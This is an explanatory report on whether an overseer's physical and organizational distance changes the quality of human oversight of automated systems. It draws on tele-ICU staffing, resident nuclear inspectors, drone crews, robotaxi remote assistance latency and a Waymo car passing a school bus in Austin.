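# Does an overseer's physical and organizational distance change the quality of AI oversight?

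## What distance means in oversight, and how quality can be measured

In human oversight, a person (the overseer) watches an automated system or other workers and corrects or stops them when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and hospitals, nuclear regulators and social media companies employed overseers long before it. Some overseers work beside the system or people they oversee. Others watch from another city over a video or data link, or sit in a central team that covers hundreds of patients, vehicles or AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction). Overseers may belong to the unit they oversee or to a separate body. Whether these differences affect how well they do the job is disputed.

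Intensive care in the University of Pennsylvania's health system shows how much an overseer's distance can vary within one organization. A bedside nurse looks after two patients, and a doctor in a remote hub can look in on either of them over an audio-video link in the room. *Operation analysis of the tele-critical care service demonstrates value delivery* (Laudanski, Huffenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hub covers 295 beds in 15 units at seven hospitals. Each shift has three or four remote nurses, one respiratory therapist and, at night, one doctor. When three nurses are on duty, each covers about a hundred beds. The bedside nurse can feel cold skin and hear a relative remark that the patient seems confused. The doctor on video sees what the camera shows, and the hub nurse works largely from records and alerts.

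If the hub nurse misses something that the bedside nurse catches, distance may not be the reason, because the hub nurse also has fifty times as many patients and less information.

### Two kinds of distance, and what travels with them

Physical distance is how far the overseer is from where the overseen actions take effect. For a drone pilot, this is the thousands of kilometers to the people under the drone, even though the controls are within reach.

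Organizational distance is how far the overseer is from the overseen unit in employer, chain of command, pay, culture and language. *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (Hood and Scott, 2000) uses an older term for much the same thing, "relational distance", which the sociologist Donald Black coined in 1976 for the social or professional gap between regulators and those they regulate. Black theorized that regulators treat those they are close to more informally and more sympathetically. Some designers of oversight recruit overseers from the group being overseen, because insiders speak its language and know where to look. Others have sought distance, as the Chinese Imperial Censorate did by taking only officials without close relatives in the bureaucracy it oversaw.

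Physical and organizational distance can vary independently. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are physically close but organizationally separate, since they work for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program* (2022), each plant has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch tests and repairs. They usually live in the surrounding community, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and limits them to seven years at any one plant. By contrast, a hospital's own specialist who advises the night shift from home is physically distant but organizationally close.

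Four other things usually change along with physical distance, and people easily mistake their effects for its own.

Distance can mean that the overseer gets less information. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes remote operation as monitoring, controlling or supervising from afar through interfaces, sensors and networks, so the overseer misses whatever the sensors miss. Bad design can also keep information from an overseer in the next room. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring suffers whenever the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

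Latency is the delay between when an event happens and when the overseer sees it, or between the overseer's command and its effect. In the extreme case, the link fails and the remote overseer can do nothing.

Span is the number of systems, patients or cases that one overseer covers at a time. It is a staffing decision, so a manager could give a remote nurse only two patients, but remote posts exist partly to stretch scarce staff. *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* describes a service with one remote nurse for up to 50 patients. Laudanski and colleagues estimate that a remote doctor can handle about 36 interactions in a twelve-hour shift, so the night doctor in Pennsylvania can attend to at most one bed in eight.

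The last is authority to act. In the service with 50 patients to a nurse, the remote doctors give and record advice but do not issue orders in place of the on-site doctor. The same remote specialists can also have different authority at different hospitals. *An In-Person and Telemedicine "Hybrid" System to Improve Cross-Border Critical Care* describes how Californian specialists helped other hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. At one hospital, they managed patients directly when its doctors asked. At two Mexican hospitals, they only discussed cases with local doctors, in one-hour sessions two mornings a week, partly because of limits on their medical licenses.

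The remedy depends on which of these is the cause. Better cameras widen the channel, more staff reduce the span, and a change of rules restores authority, all without moving anybody. A clean test of physical distance would hold all four constant, but they seldom stay constant in real workplaces.

Three arrangements recur across industries. In embedded oversight, the overseer is on the spot and works with the unit or system, although the nuclear inspectors work with it less closely than this definition suggests. In remote oversight, the overseer is elsewhere and depends on a data, video or text link. In centralized oversight, one team covers many sites or systems from one organization, usually, but not always, remotely. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* describes a Tokyo support center in the same hospital as 45 of the beds it serves and 15 kilometers from the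 other 15. The Californian specialists were remote but not centralized, since they worked from home, from the office or on mobile devices.

### Situational awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Situational awareness is the standard term for an overseer's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1988: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. At a bedside, the first level is seeing that blood pressure has dropped, the second is realizing that the patient is bleeding internally, and the third is expecting shock within the hour. Accurate numbers on a screen guarantee an overseer only the first level.

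The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, where situational awareness predicted performance. The count includes only positive findings, so it shows that the link has been found in many settings but not how often researchers looked for it and failed to find it. In a team, awareness also has to reach the member who needs it. For example, staff at a hub cannot use what a bedside nurse knows but has not passed on.

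People who only watch an automated process tend to lose track of its state and then respond slowly or wrongly when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. This happens because attention drifts, watching is a more passive way of taking in information than doing, the feedback from manual control disappears, and skills fade. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes what Endsley called the automation conundrum: the more reliable the system, the less its overseers attend to it, and the less able they are to step in when they need to. The review includes an estimate that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they can take over, during which a car moving at 50 kilometers an hour travels 375 meters.

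Those people are sitting inside the machine they oversee. Being out of the loop therefore comes from having a passive role, and it can happen at no physical distance. Remote and centralized posts are often passive too, so a comparison of near and far overseers may also be comparing active and passive roles. Researchers have long discussed intermediate levels of automation, which leave the person some of the work, as a remedy, for instance in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Where a system is too fast for that, the National Academies describe people as "on the loop", meaning that they aren't expected to step in before an error occurs and can only switch the automation off or change its behavior afterward.

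### Moral engagement

An overseer can understand a situation well and not care much about it. Moral engagement means treating the people affected as real and oneself as answerable for what happens to them. Psychologists have studied this sense of responsibility in bystanders. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's model, which *Empowering bystanders* applies to academic bullying, a witness must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, take personal responsibility, choose a way to help and carry it out. A witness who fails at one step does not reach the next. The presence of other people undermines the sense of responsibility, because each witness assumes that another will act, and an overseer in a central team always has colleagues who might. Feeling answerable also depends on having a real choice. In the drone-crash experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful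 choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is an effect of authority, but it could be mistaken for an effect of distance wherever remote staff have less authority.

### Quality as a chain of four links

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Breaking oversight into four steps helps show where distance might reduce its effectiveness. The overseer must notice the problem, judge it correctly, decide to act, and act effectively and in time. If each step has a probability of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the share of harms averted is the product of the four probabilities.

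Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four links holds nine times in ten. The overseer then averts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the harms that would otherwise occur. If one link falls to 0.5, perhaps because the overseer has to ask permission and often gets it too late, the share drops to about 36%. Even if a sharper camera then made one of the other links perfect, the share would rise only to about 40%.

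In practice, the links are not independent. A poor video feed makes it harder both to notice a problem and to judge it, and people who expect others to ignore their advice may look less carefully. Multiplying the figures still works if each is conditional on the steps before it, but a change in one link may also change the others.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which an overseer with a broken stop button may lack. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could be done about it. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Fitting intentions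 means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. On their account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible.

The conditions line up with the links roughly as follows.

| Link | Conditions it mainly depends on | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Epistemic access, self-control | Thin channel, large span, passive watching |
| Judge | Epistemic access | Thin channel, unfamiliar culture or language |
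| Decide | Fitting intentions, self-control | Weak moral engagement, conflicting loyalties |
| Act in time and with effect | Causal power | Latency, missing authority |

Self-control appears twice because Sterz and colleagues use it to cover attention as well as resolve. In their example, the job of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it. Such an overseer fails at the first link, even with good intentions and a working stop button. Accountability is harder to place. Having to explain their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand.

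### False alarms and the need for a standard

The chain counts only harms averted, so an overseer who stopped every decision would score perfectly. It leaves out false alarms, which are interventions where nothing was wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 decisions by a system would do harm. An overseer with all four links at 0.9 averts six or seven of the ten. If the same overseer also stops 2% of the 990 harmless decisions, or about 20, then three in four interventions are mistakes. The interventions are still worthwhile overall if a harm is more than about three times as bad as a needless stop, which is more likely in an intensive care unit than in spam sorting.

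Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty cases from sound ones from how much evidence they want before they call a case faulty. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, an on-site overseer might flag 84% of faulty cases and 16% of sound ones, while a remote colleague working over a video link flags 69% and 7%. For both, d′ is about 2. The remote overseer can tell faulty cases from sound ones about as well, but wants more evidence before flagging a case. Anyone who compared only the number of faults caught would wrongly conclude that the video link made faults harder to detect.

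All of these measures work only if people agree on which cases are faulty. Agreement is easy when a car hits a wall. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a hiring system invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male ones. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the standard the system's provider has set in the example. But with numbers this small, one more invitation to a woman would have closed the gap, and the law often leaves the overseer or a supervisor to decide whether the output is really unfair. Two overseers who disagree about that may both be doing the job well, and counting their misses and false alarms can't show which of them is better until someone settles the standard.

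## Three views on whether distance matters

People who agree on what counts as a fault can still disagree about how close an overseer should be to the work. Some want overseers close to whatever they oversee. Others think distance does little harm and has large benefits, mainly because it lets scarce experts cover more places. A third group thinks most of the trouble blamed on distance comes from other problems that can be fixed, such as a poor video feed or an overseer's lack of authority to give orders. Hardly anyone holds one of these views about every kind of work. Most of the people quoted here are arguing about a single job, and several concede a good deal to the other views.

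### The case for closeness

An on-site overseer notices things that nobody thought to build a sensor for. For example, a bedside nurse can notice cold skin without looking for it, but a remote doctor has to know there is something to look at before zooming in.

An on-site overseer can also act without help. If the link drops or the machine doesn't respond to a command, somebody in the room can cut the power, while a remote overseer has to find a person there and persuade them to do it. People who work on-site also get to know their colleagues well enough to tell when a normally calm one sounds worried. Those who share the danger have a further reason to care, since a safety driver who misses a red light may be in the crash.

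In letters to seven companies, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts argues that all remote assistants for robotaxis should work in the United States (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These assistants respond to queries from the vehicles or advise them without steering. Markey says that someone thousands of kilometers away may be looking at video that is already out of date, and he cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made people drive worse. He also fears that hostile forces could seize an overseas center and gain something close to a driver's control over thousands of cars, and that its staff might answer to foreign law instead of American data-protection rules. He adds that many states let people do the job without a driver's license, although it requires a good knowledge of traffic law.

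Very little of this concerns physical distance itself. Delay is a property of the channel, a license is a qualification, and foreign law is a form of organizational distance. The delay argument also draws on remote driving, which is a different job from remote assistance. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, no research has yet established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Markey's best reply would be that an inspector can check a control center's address in an afternoon, whereas outsiders depend on the companies for figures on delay, and some of the seven gave none.

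In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2017) worries about moral engagement instead. He describes eight mechanisms by which people who do harm avoid blaming themselves for it, and he finds them throughout the American drone program. One is not seeing the result, which leaves people feeling that they have nothing to answer for. Others come from the way the work is organized. Officials pass decisions up to their superiors, groups decide so that no member feels responsible, and planners divide the killing into small tasks that each look harmless. Slang is another mechanism, as when drone staff call the file on a suspect a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "jackpot".

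Bandura concedes that drone crews see the people they kill in close-up, and that many suffer for it. His argument about organizational distance is therefore stronger than his argument about physical distance, and it applies well beyond war. A reviewer who handles one of five steps, and whose manager signs off on the result, could stop feeling answerable even while working one floor above the people affected.

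David Grossman, a retired American lieutenant colonel who writes on the psychology of killing, ties the effect more directly to physical distance. As Blair and House (2017) summarize his argument in *Avengers in Wrath*, a soldier who kills hand to hand perceives the victim with all five senses, while an artillery crew firing at a map square knows only in the abstract that people will die. On this account, soldiers who kill at close range feel the most and are also the most likely to be traumatized.

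### The case for reach

A distant expert is often the only one available. Few senior intensive care doctors want to work nights, and those who do are less alert. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta addressed both problems by sending its own doctors and nurses to Perth, Australia, which is twelve hours ahead. They still work for Emory, though they are about as far from their patients as anyone on Earth can be. According to Emory University's *Emory cares for ICU patients remotely, turning 'night into day' from Australia* (2018), staff start work at seven in the morning in Perth, when it is seven in the evening in Atlanta. They work in pairs, usually a doctor and a nurse, for eight to sixteen weeks at a time. Timothy Buchman, one of the program's founders, says that staff worked more efficiently and felt better during an earlier six-month trial in Sydney. He is describing his own program and gives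 no figures for the trial, but the reasoning for working by day doesn't depend on them.

Distance may even make it easier for staff to ask for help, and an overseer can't learn of a problem that staff keep to themselves. In *Hospital ICUs bring daylight to night shifts*, Katie Casey, a nurse practitioner at an Emory hospital, told Jonathan Serrie that at three in the morning it is hard to decide whether a problem is serious enough to call a doctor. Milad Sharifpour, a doctor covering Atlanta from Perth, said that he got more calls now that they didn't wake him up.

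Emory's remote team works alongside the bedside staff, who remain the primary caregivers. Cheryl Hiddleson, who runs the remote center, calls the team "a second pair of eyes" in Emory University's *Emory Critical Care Network Ready for Current Realities and Future Needs*. Markey, by contrast, is worried about cars without drivers. Some of the apparent disagreement about distance is about whether the remote overseer supports a person on site or replaces one.

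Companies with driverless vehicles have to defend replacement, and they mainly argue that the remote person isn't driving. Gerardo Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if no assistant answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo, in its own reply to Markey, explains that its agents answer questions from cars rather than watching them. When a situation is unclear, the car sends a question to whichever qualified agent is free, then uses or rejects the answer. The exchange takes seconds, the car keeps control throughout, and the agent then returns to the pool. Pooling allows about 70 agents to serve 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and if one center goes down, another takes over its work.

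Waymo argues that, for delay, physical distance matters much less than "network distance", meaning the quality of the connection. Its two American centers are more than 1,600 kilometers apart but have the same median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds. From the Philippines, the delay is 250 milliseconds, and Markey's office considers that gap a refutation of Waymo's argument. The extra 100 milliseconds matters a lot to someone steering a car, which travels about 1.4 meters in that time at 50 kilometers an hour. It matters much less to someone who needs several seconds to answer a question, provided the car actually checks the answer against the road in front of it. Even so, Waymo reserves its most complex work, such as handling collisions and talking to the police, for a team based entirely in the United States.

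Another argument for distance is that it helps people stay calm. Defenders of remote warfare point out that soldiers under fire may act out of fear, anger or grief, whereas a crew in no danger can wait. But a remote post doesn't guarantee calm or rest. Aurora's assistants work twelve-hour day or night shifts from Texas and Pennsylvania, so the night crew is presumably as tired as any other. Emory's staff were rested because someone had planned around the time zones.

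Some people defend organizational distance because they want overseers to be independent of the people they oversee, as the resident nuclear inspectors are. Companies sometimes rely on outsiders for this independence. Waymo, for example, cites an audit by an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, in support of its remote assistance program.

### Distance as a stand-in

Peter Lee, a University of Portsmouth researcher who studies British drone crews, argues in *The Distance Paradox* that physical and psychological distance grew together for most of the Royal Air Force's history. A fighter pilot in 1918 opened fire from about 90 meters. Bomber crews over Cologne in the Second World War saw a burning city but no individual people, and by 2003 the air force had a cruise missile that aircraft could launch from more than 500 kilometers away. Lee thinks drones broke this trend, rather than continuing it as critics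 assumed, because a crew on another continent now gets roughly the view the fighter pilot had and may watch the same person for weeks.

Blair, a drone pilot, and House, a counselor to drone crews, propose that the relevant distance is cognitive distance, which depends on resolution (how clearly the crew can see the target) and dwell time (how long they watch). Snipers and drone crews have plenty of both, while artillery crews have little of either. By the same logic, a doctor who follows one patient by video all night may be closer than a colleague who walks past the bed twice. Blair and House acknowledge that their model leaves out the effect of shared danger, one of the things advocates of closeness care about most. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, was not persuaded by Lee either, and maintains that people at war can be morally engaged in the mission while disengaging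 from the killing.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, similarly blame lapses of attention and understanding on badly presented information and passive roles. Both can occur without any distance.

If the problem lies in the channel, better design should fix it, and designers of ship control centers have tried. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation for steering vessels from shore, which a team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed over seven rounds of design. The early versions included a single screen in a van. The final version is a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and touch feedback in the controls, and the team tested the workstation on a small autonomous ferry. Ole Andreas Alsos, one of the designers, says the aim is "creating presence". He and his colleagues want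 remote operation to succeed, so they partly belong with the advocates of reach. But if creating presence takes seven rounds of design, distance is a disadvantage until designers compensate for it.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is more interested in accountability. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an assistant who tells a car the color of a traffic light has done part of the driving, whatever the company calls it. He wants to know what qualifications and licenses these assistants have, which jurisdiction they fall under, who is accountable, and whether the car and assistant together are safe enough. A well-trained assistant in the Philippines, working for a company that accepts liability in American courts, might satisfy most of these concerns, while an unqualified assistant near the car would not.

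The stand-in view can become true by definition. Cold skin, a smell of smoke and a worried tone of voice are all information, so when a distant overseer misses them, anyone can blame a limited communication channel and conclude that distance had no effect. The view is worth arguing about only if its supporters name fixes that somebody could buy and predict that those fixes will close the gap between near and far overseers.

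The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill described by Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, draws on all three views. It would require a person on board when an autonomous vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. In other cases it would allow remote staff, who would need the proper license and whose monitoring time would count as driving time. An advisory committee would consider limits on how many vehicles one person may cover. Remote staff would also have to be in the United States, which is a rule about jurisdiction more than distance. It would let a remote driver in Maine take charge of a truck in San Diego, some 4,000 kilometers away, but would bar a driver in Tijuana, just across the border. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. It had not become law by November, when Steve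 Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged Congress to drop it.

### Five cruxes

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Can a remote overseer understand enough? Every feed leaves something out. What matters is whether the missing part would have changed the decision.
2. Does distance dull moral engagement? Being far from people and not seeing them used to go together, and a good camera now separates them. Shared danger is harder to transmit.
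3. Do distant overseers give advice, and does anyone follow it? Emory's doctor in Perth got more calls, but a bedside team that asks for an opinion may still ignore it.
4. Does pooling many systems help or overload? Pooling works best when problems arrive independently. A power cut that confuses every robotaxi in a city at once could swamp the whole team.
5. Does organizational distance bring ignorance or independence? It can bring both. An outsider may fail to recognize a problem, and an insider may recognize it and let it pass, so the answer depends on which happens more often.

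| Crux | Closeness | Reach | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Remote overseers miss cues that matter, even with good equipment | They see enough for the decisions they have to make | They do about as well as anyone once the feed is clear and prompt |
| Moral engagement | It weakens with distance | It holds up, and judgment is calmer | It depends on how well the overseer sees the people affected, and on who answers for the outcome |
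| Advice | Remote overseers hold back, and people on the spot discount strangers | People ask more often and welcome expert help | People follow it where the overseer has clear authority |
| Pooling | Overseers know no single case well and miss things | Every site gets a specialist when it needs one | It helps until the workload is too high, whether the team is near or far |
| Organizational distance | Outsiders misread local people, language and rules | Outsiders report what insiders would excuse | It depends on training, pay and whom the overseer answers to |

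Many possible findings would fit more than one view. If remote overseers do worse than those on site, for example, that would fit both the closeness view and the stand-in view. The most useful studies for telling these two apart keep the overseer in the same place and change the feed, the workload or the authority.

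## What a remote overseer can see and understand

Teleoperation means driving or guiding a vehicle from somewhere else. It is a good test of whether a remote overseer can understand enough, because engineers can compare a remote driver with one in the seat doing the same task. They can also restore some of what the remote driver lacks, such as the feel of movement or a wider view, and see whether the difference in performance shrinks.

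### What a video link leaves out

A remote driver sees only what the cameras cover and has to remember where each one points, whereas a driver in the seat can look left without losing track of which way is forward. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned the robot's camera to inspect something and forgot to turn it back. The operator thought the camera was facing forward when it was facing 90 degrees to the left, and drove the robot into the crowd.

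Remote overseers also have more trouble judging depth. When people move, nearby objects cross their view faster than distant ones, and the brain uses the difference to estimate distance. A forward-facing camera conveys less of this effect, and poor image quality removes other depth cues. If the system carries sound, the overseer has to hear it over the noise of the control room.

A remote driver watching an ordinary screen cannot feel the push of the seat as the car accelerates or the grip of the tires on the road. Without these sensations, speed is difficult to judge. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, suggest that tests of remote drivers' awareness should include questions about the car's speed and the slope of the road, which drivers normally sense partly through the body. Ships' crews also rely on feeling motion. In rough seas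 they often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand to feel how the ship is moving, which nobody can do from shore.

Designers try to show some of these sensations visually. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the control stations of Vay, a company whose remote drivers steer cars through Las Vegas. Three screens show the camera feeds, headphones carry the traffic noise, and the steering wheel pushes back against the driver's hands. The display gives the car's acceleration as a number, so a remote driver has to read how hard the car is braking instead of feeling it. It also draws the planned path with an extra meter on each side, in case someone opens the door of a parked car.

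A remote link can also show an operator more than the view through a windshield. The car's cameras cover several directions at once, its other sensors detect things that people can't see, and other cars in the fleet can report a closed road. Mutzenich and colleagues accept that this may improve a remote operator's awareness in some respects. They are more worried about detachment, because some operators describe driving "deaf" or feeling as if they were playing a game.

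### Arriving in the middle

A driver in the car has also seen what happened in the last few minutes. Suppose a crowd is blocking the road. A driver who has just seen a cyclist fall knows that the people are gathered around someone who may be hurt, and that the car should not edge through them as it might through a crowd of shoppers. A remote assistant who joins at that moment sees only a crowd. In Endsley's model, people build up situational awareness over the course of a task, but an assistant who serves a whole fleet has to start from nothing at every call.

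Mutzenich and colleagues review several studies that suggest how long this takes. People who watched videos of a three-lane road needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. People sitting in partly automated cars took back control in about 3 seconds on average in one study, and in 5 to 8 seconds in another, where they had been playing on a tablet. This comparison overstates the advantage of being in the car, because taking the wheel is easier than describing the traffic. Saghafian and colleagues cite an estimate of 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task, which suggests that people in the car also need longer to understand the situation fully than to take the wheel.

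How quickly a remote overseer understands a problem depends heavily on whether the vehicle can report what is wrong. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy. They needed 162 seconds when the vehicle sent a help request without a reason. The operators were remote in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference. This fits the stand-in view, although problems that a vehicle can't identify are probably also harder for people to identify.

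A specific request directs the overseer toward whatever the vehicle has identified as a problem, and perhaps away from something the vehicle has missed.

Replays could show operators some of what they missed. AnyConnect, a software company, can give operators video, sound and data from a few minutes before the call. But watching a replay takes time, and Mutzenich and colleagues think it depends on the situation whether a replay is more useful than the live picture.

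### When more information makes things worse

If lost information is the problem, restoring some of it should help. Clare Mutzenich, a psychologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested this in several experiments. She and her colleagues first had to find out what people notice in a remote scene. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), they showed ten people eight videos of driving on four types of road. Whenever a video stopped, the participants described what was happening and what might happen next.

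Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), develops a test of awareness with questions about the surroundings, possible hazards, the driving itself and other road users. She then used 16 driving videos to test whether a rear-view picture or sound would improve people's scores. Among 94 participants, awareness was worse with the rear-view picture. The picture may have taken attention away from the road ahead. Drivers can check a mirror when they have a reason to, but these participants were watching an unfamiliar scene and didn't know which part of it would matter.

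How a system presents information also matters. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, 52 people made decisions about driving scenes filmed in all directions, and they were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a screen. A five-person study of remote forklift work, which compared flat and curved monitors, found that the choice of camera views was a strength of remote operation, although a pop-up message could cover the fork camera's picture.

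Some of these results support the stand-in view, since people at the same distance did better or worse depending on the display. They also show that designers can't simply add every missing cue. But none of the video experiments had a comparison group in a real car, so they can't show how much of the gap a good display would close.

### The same people inside and outside the car

Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *A Motion for No Motion*, had twenty people drive a real Toyota Prius around a small test track in three ways: from the driver's seat, from a remote station, and from the same station with a platform that reproduced the car's movements. The order varied, so practice should not have favored any of the three. A safety driver was in the car, and remote driving was limited to 11 kilometers an hour.

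Participants rated their situational awareness more than 30% higher in the car than at the remote station. They rated their workload about 70% higher when driving remotely than in the car, and more than 80% higher with the moving platform.

Their driving suffered much less. They kept to the middle of the lane about equally well in all three conditions. When driving remotely, they left a wider gap around an obstacle and stopped farther short of a line. Average results on these tasks mostly differed by less than 10%. People may have made up for the poorer view by concentrating harder, which is easier at 11 kilometers an hour than in city traffic. The awareness ratings may also partly reflect how strange remote driving felt, since participants rated themselves and had little practice.

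The moving platform helped people sense the road surface but produced no significant improvement in overall awareness, workload or driving. The failure of this equipment to close the gap gives some support to the case for closeness, but the platform left the limits of the cameras and a delay of roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds in place. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took part in the research, and its summary, *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), suggests that a simple station without motion could be enough for slow driving in places such as parking lots and logistics centers.

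Experiments with real vehicles tend to be small. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people steered a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course using different camera and overhead views. The paper lists three earlier studies with only eight participants each.

Records from Las Vegas cover much more driving. Hans, who works for Vay, and Adamy analyzed 14,292 kilometers driven by 25 remote drivers in training on public roads, with a safety driver in each car. The safety driver could brake or steer at any time, so each trip paired a remote driver with an on-site overseer. Safety drivers stepped in because of a remote driver's mistake 183 times, about once every 78 kilometers.

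In many of these cases, the remote driver had understood the situation. Drivers with less than 200 kilometers of remote experience braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light 27 times, and in 25 of those cases they had seen it and called it out. Hans and Adamy suggest that these drivers had not yet adapted to a display that partly replaces physical sensations with pictures. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which analyzes the same 183 interventions, also points to delay and limited physical feedback. Of the four links, noticing and judging failed less often than acting in time.

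Practice seemed to help a lot. Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 kilometers and then leveled off. Drivers with less than 200 kilometers of experience left their lane in slow turns about once every 197 kilometers, compared with once every 5,080 kilometers for more experienced drivers. But the second figure is based on only two incidents, and only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 kilometers. If weaker drivers left early, their departure explains part of the improvement. The study had no comparison group driving from inside the car, and Hans and Adamy can't say how many of the mistakes would have become dangerous without the safety driver.

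### What delay costs

At 35 miles an hour, a car travels 15.6 meters a second. Multiplying this speed by the delay gives the distance the car travels before a picture reaches the remote overseer or a reply reaches the car. For Waymo's American centers, where the delay is 0.15 seconds, the distance is about 2.3 meters. The table applies the same calculation to the figures that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published. A dash means the office gave no figure.

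| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance at 35 mph | Worst case | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.6–2.2 m | 500 ms | 7.8 m |
| Waymo, American centers | 150 ms | 2.3 m | – | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m | – | – |
| Waymo, overseas | 250 ms | 3.9 m | – | – |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 ms | 4.7 m | – | – |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 ms | 1.3 m | – | – |
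| Zoox | – | – | 333 ms | 5.2 m |

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas, yet its assistants across the Pacific receive information from cars sooner than Motional's assistants, who are in the same country as their cars. The companies may not all measure delay in the same way, but the comparison supports Waymo's argument that connection quality can matter more than distance.

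Typical figures also don't show how slow the slowest messages are. Waymo reports medians, so half of its messages take at least that long. May Mobility has one of the fastest typical connections in the table but also the slowest stated worst case.

When someone steers a car remotely, the delays in both directions add up. If commands took as long to reach the car as the picture takes to reach the overseer, someone steering from Waymo's overseas center would face a delay of half a second. At 35 miles an hour, the car would travel 7.8 meters in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Steering also requires constant small corrections, and a driver who sees no response to one may turn the wheel further, then find that the car has turned too much. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes direct remote control as highly dependent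 on the delay and stability of the mobile network.

Network delay matters less when a remote assistant only advises the car. A car that has stopped to wait for advice covers no distance, although the scene around it may change. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters a second moves 35 centimeters during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, and another 14 meters if the assistant then takes ten seconds to look and answer. A faster network would do little to reduce the total.

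Slow speeds make remote steering easier too. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car would travel about 1.1 meters in 250 milliseconds. But Tesla gave no figures for its delay, so outsiders can't calculate how far its cars would actually travel during it.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. The weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

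Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The assistant was in the United States, so an overseas location can't explain this mistake. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection could have given the assistant outdated information. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus and several vehicles had passed before the assistant answered. A much longer delay, a poor view of the signals or carelessness could each have led to the same answer, and the NTSB account does not establish what the assistant saw.

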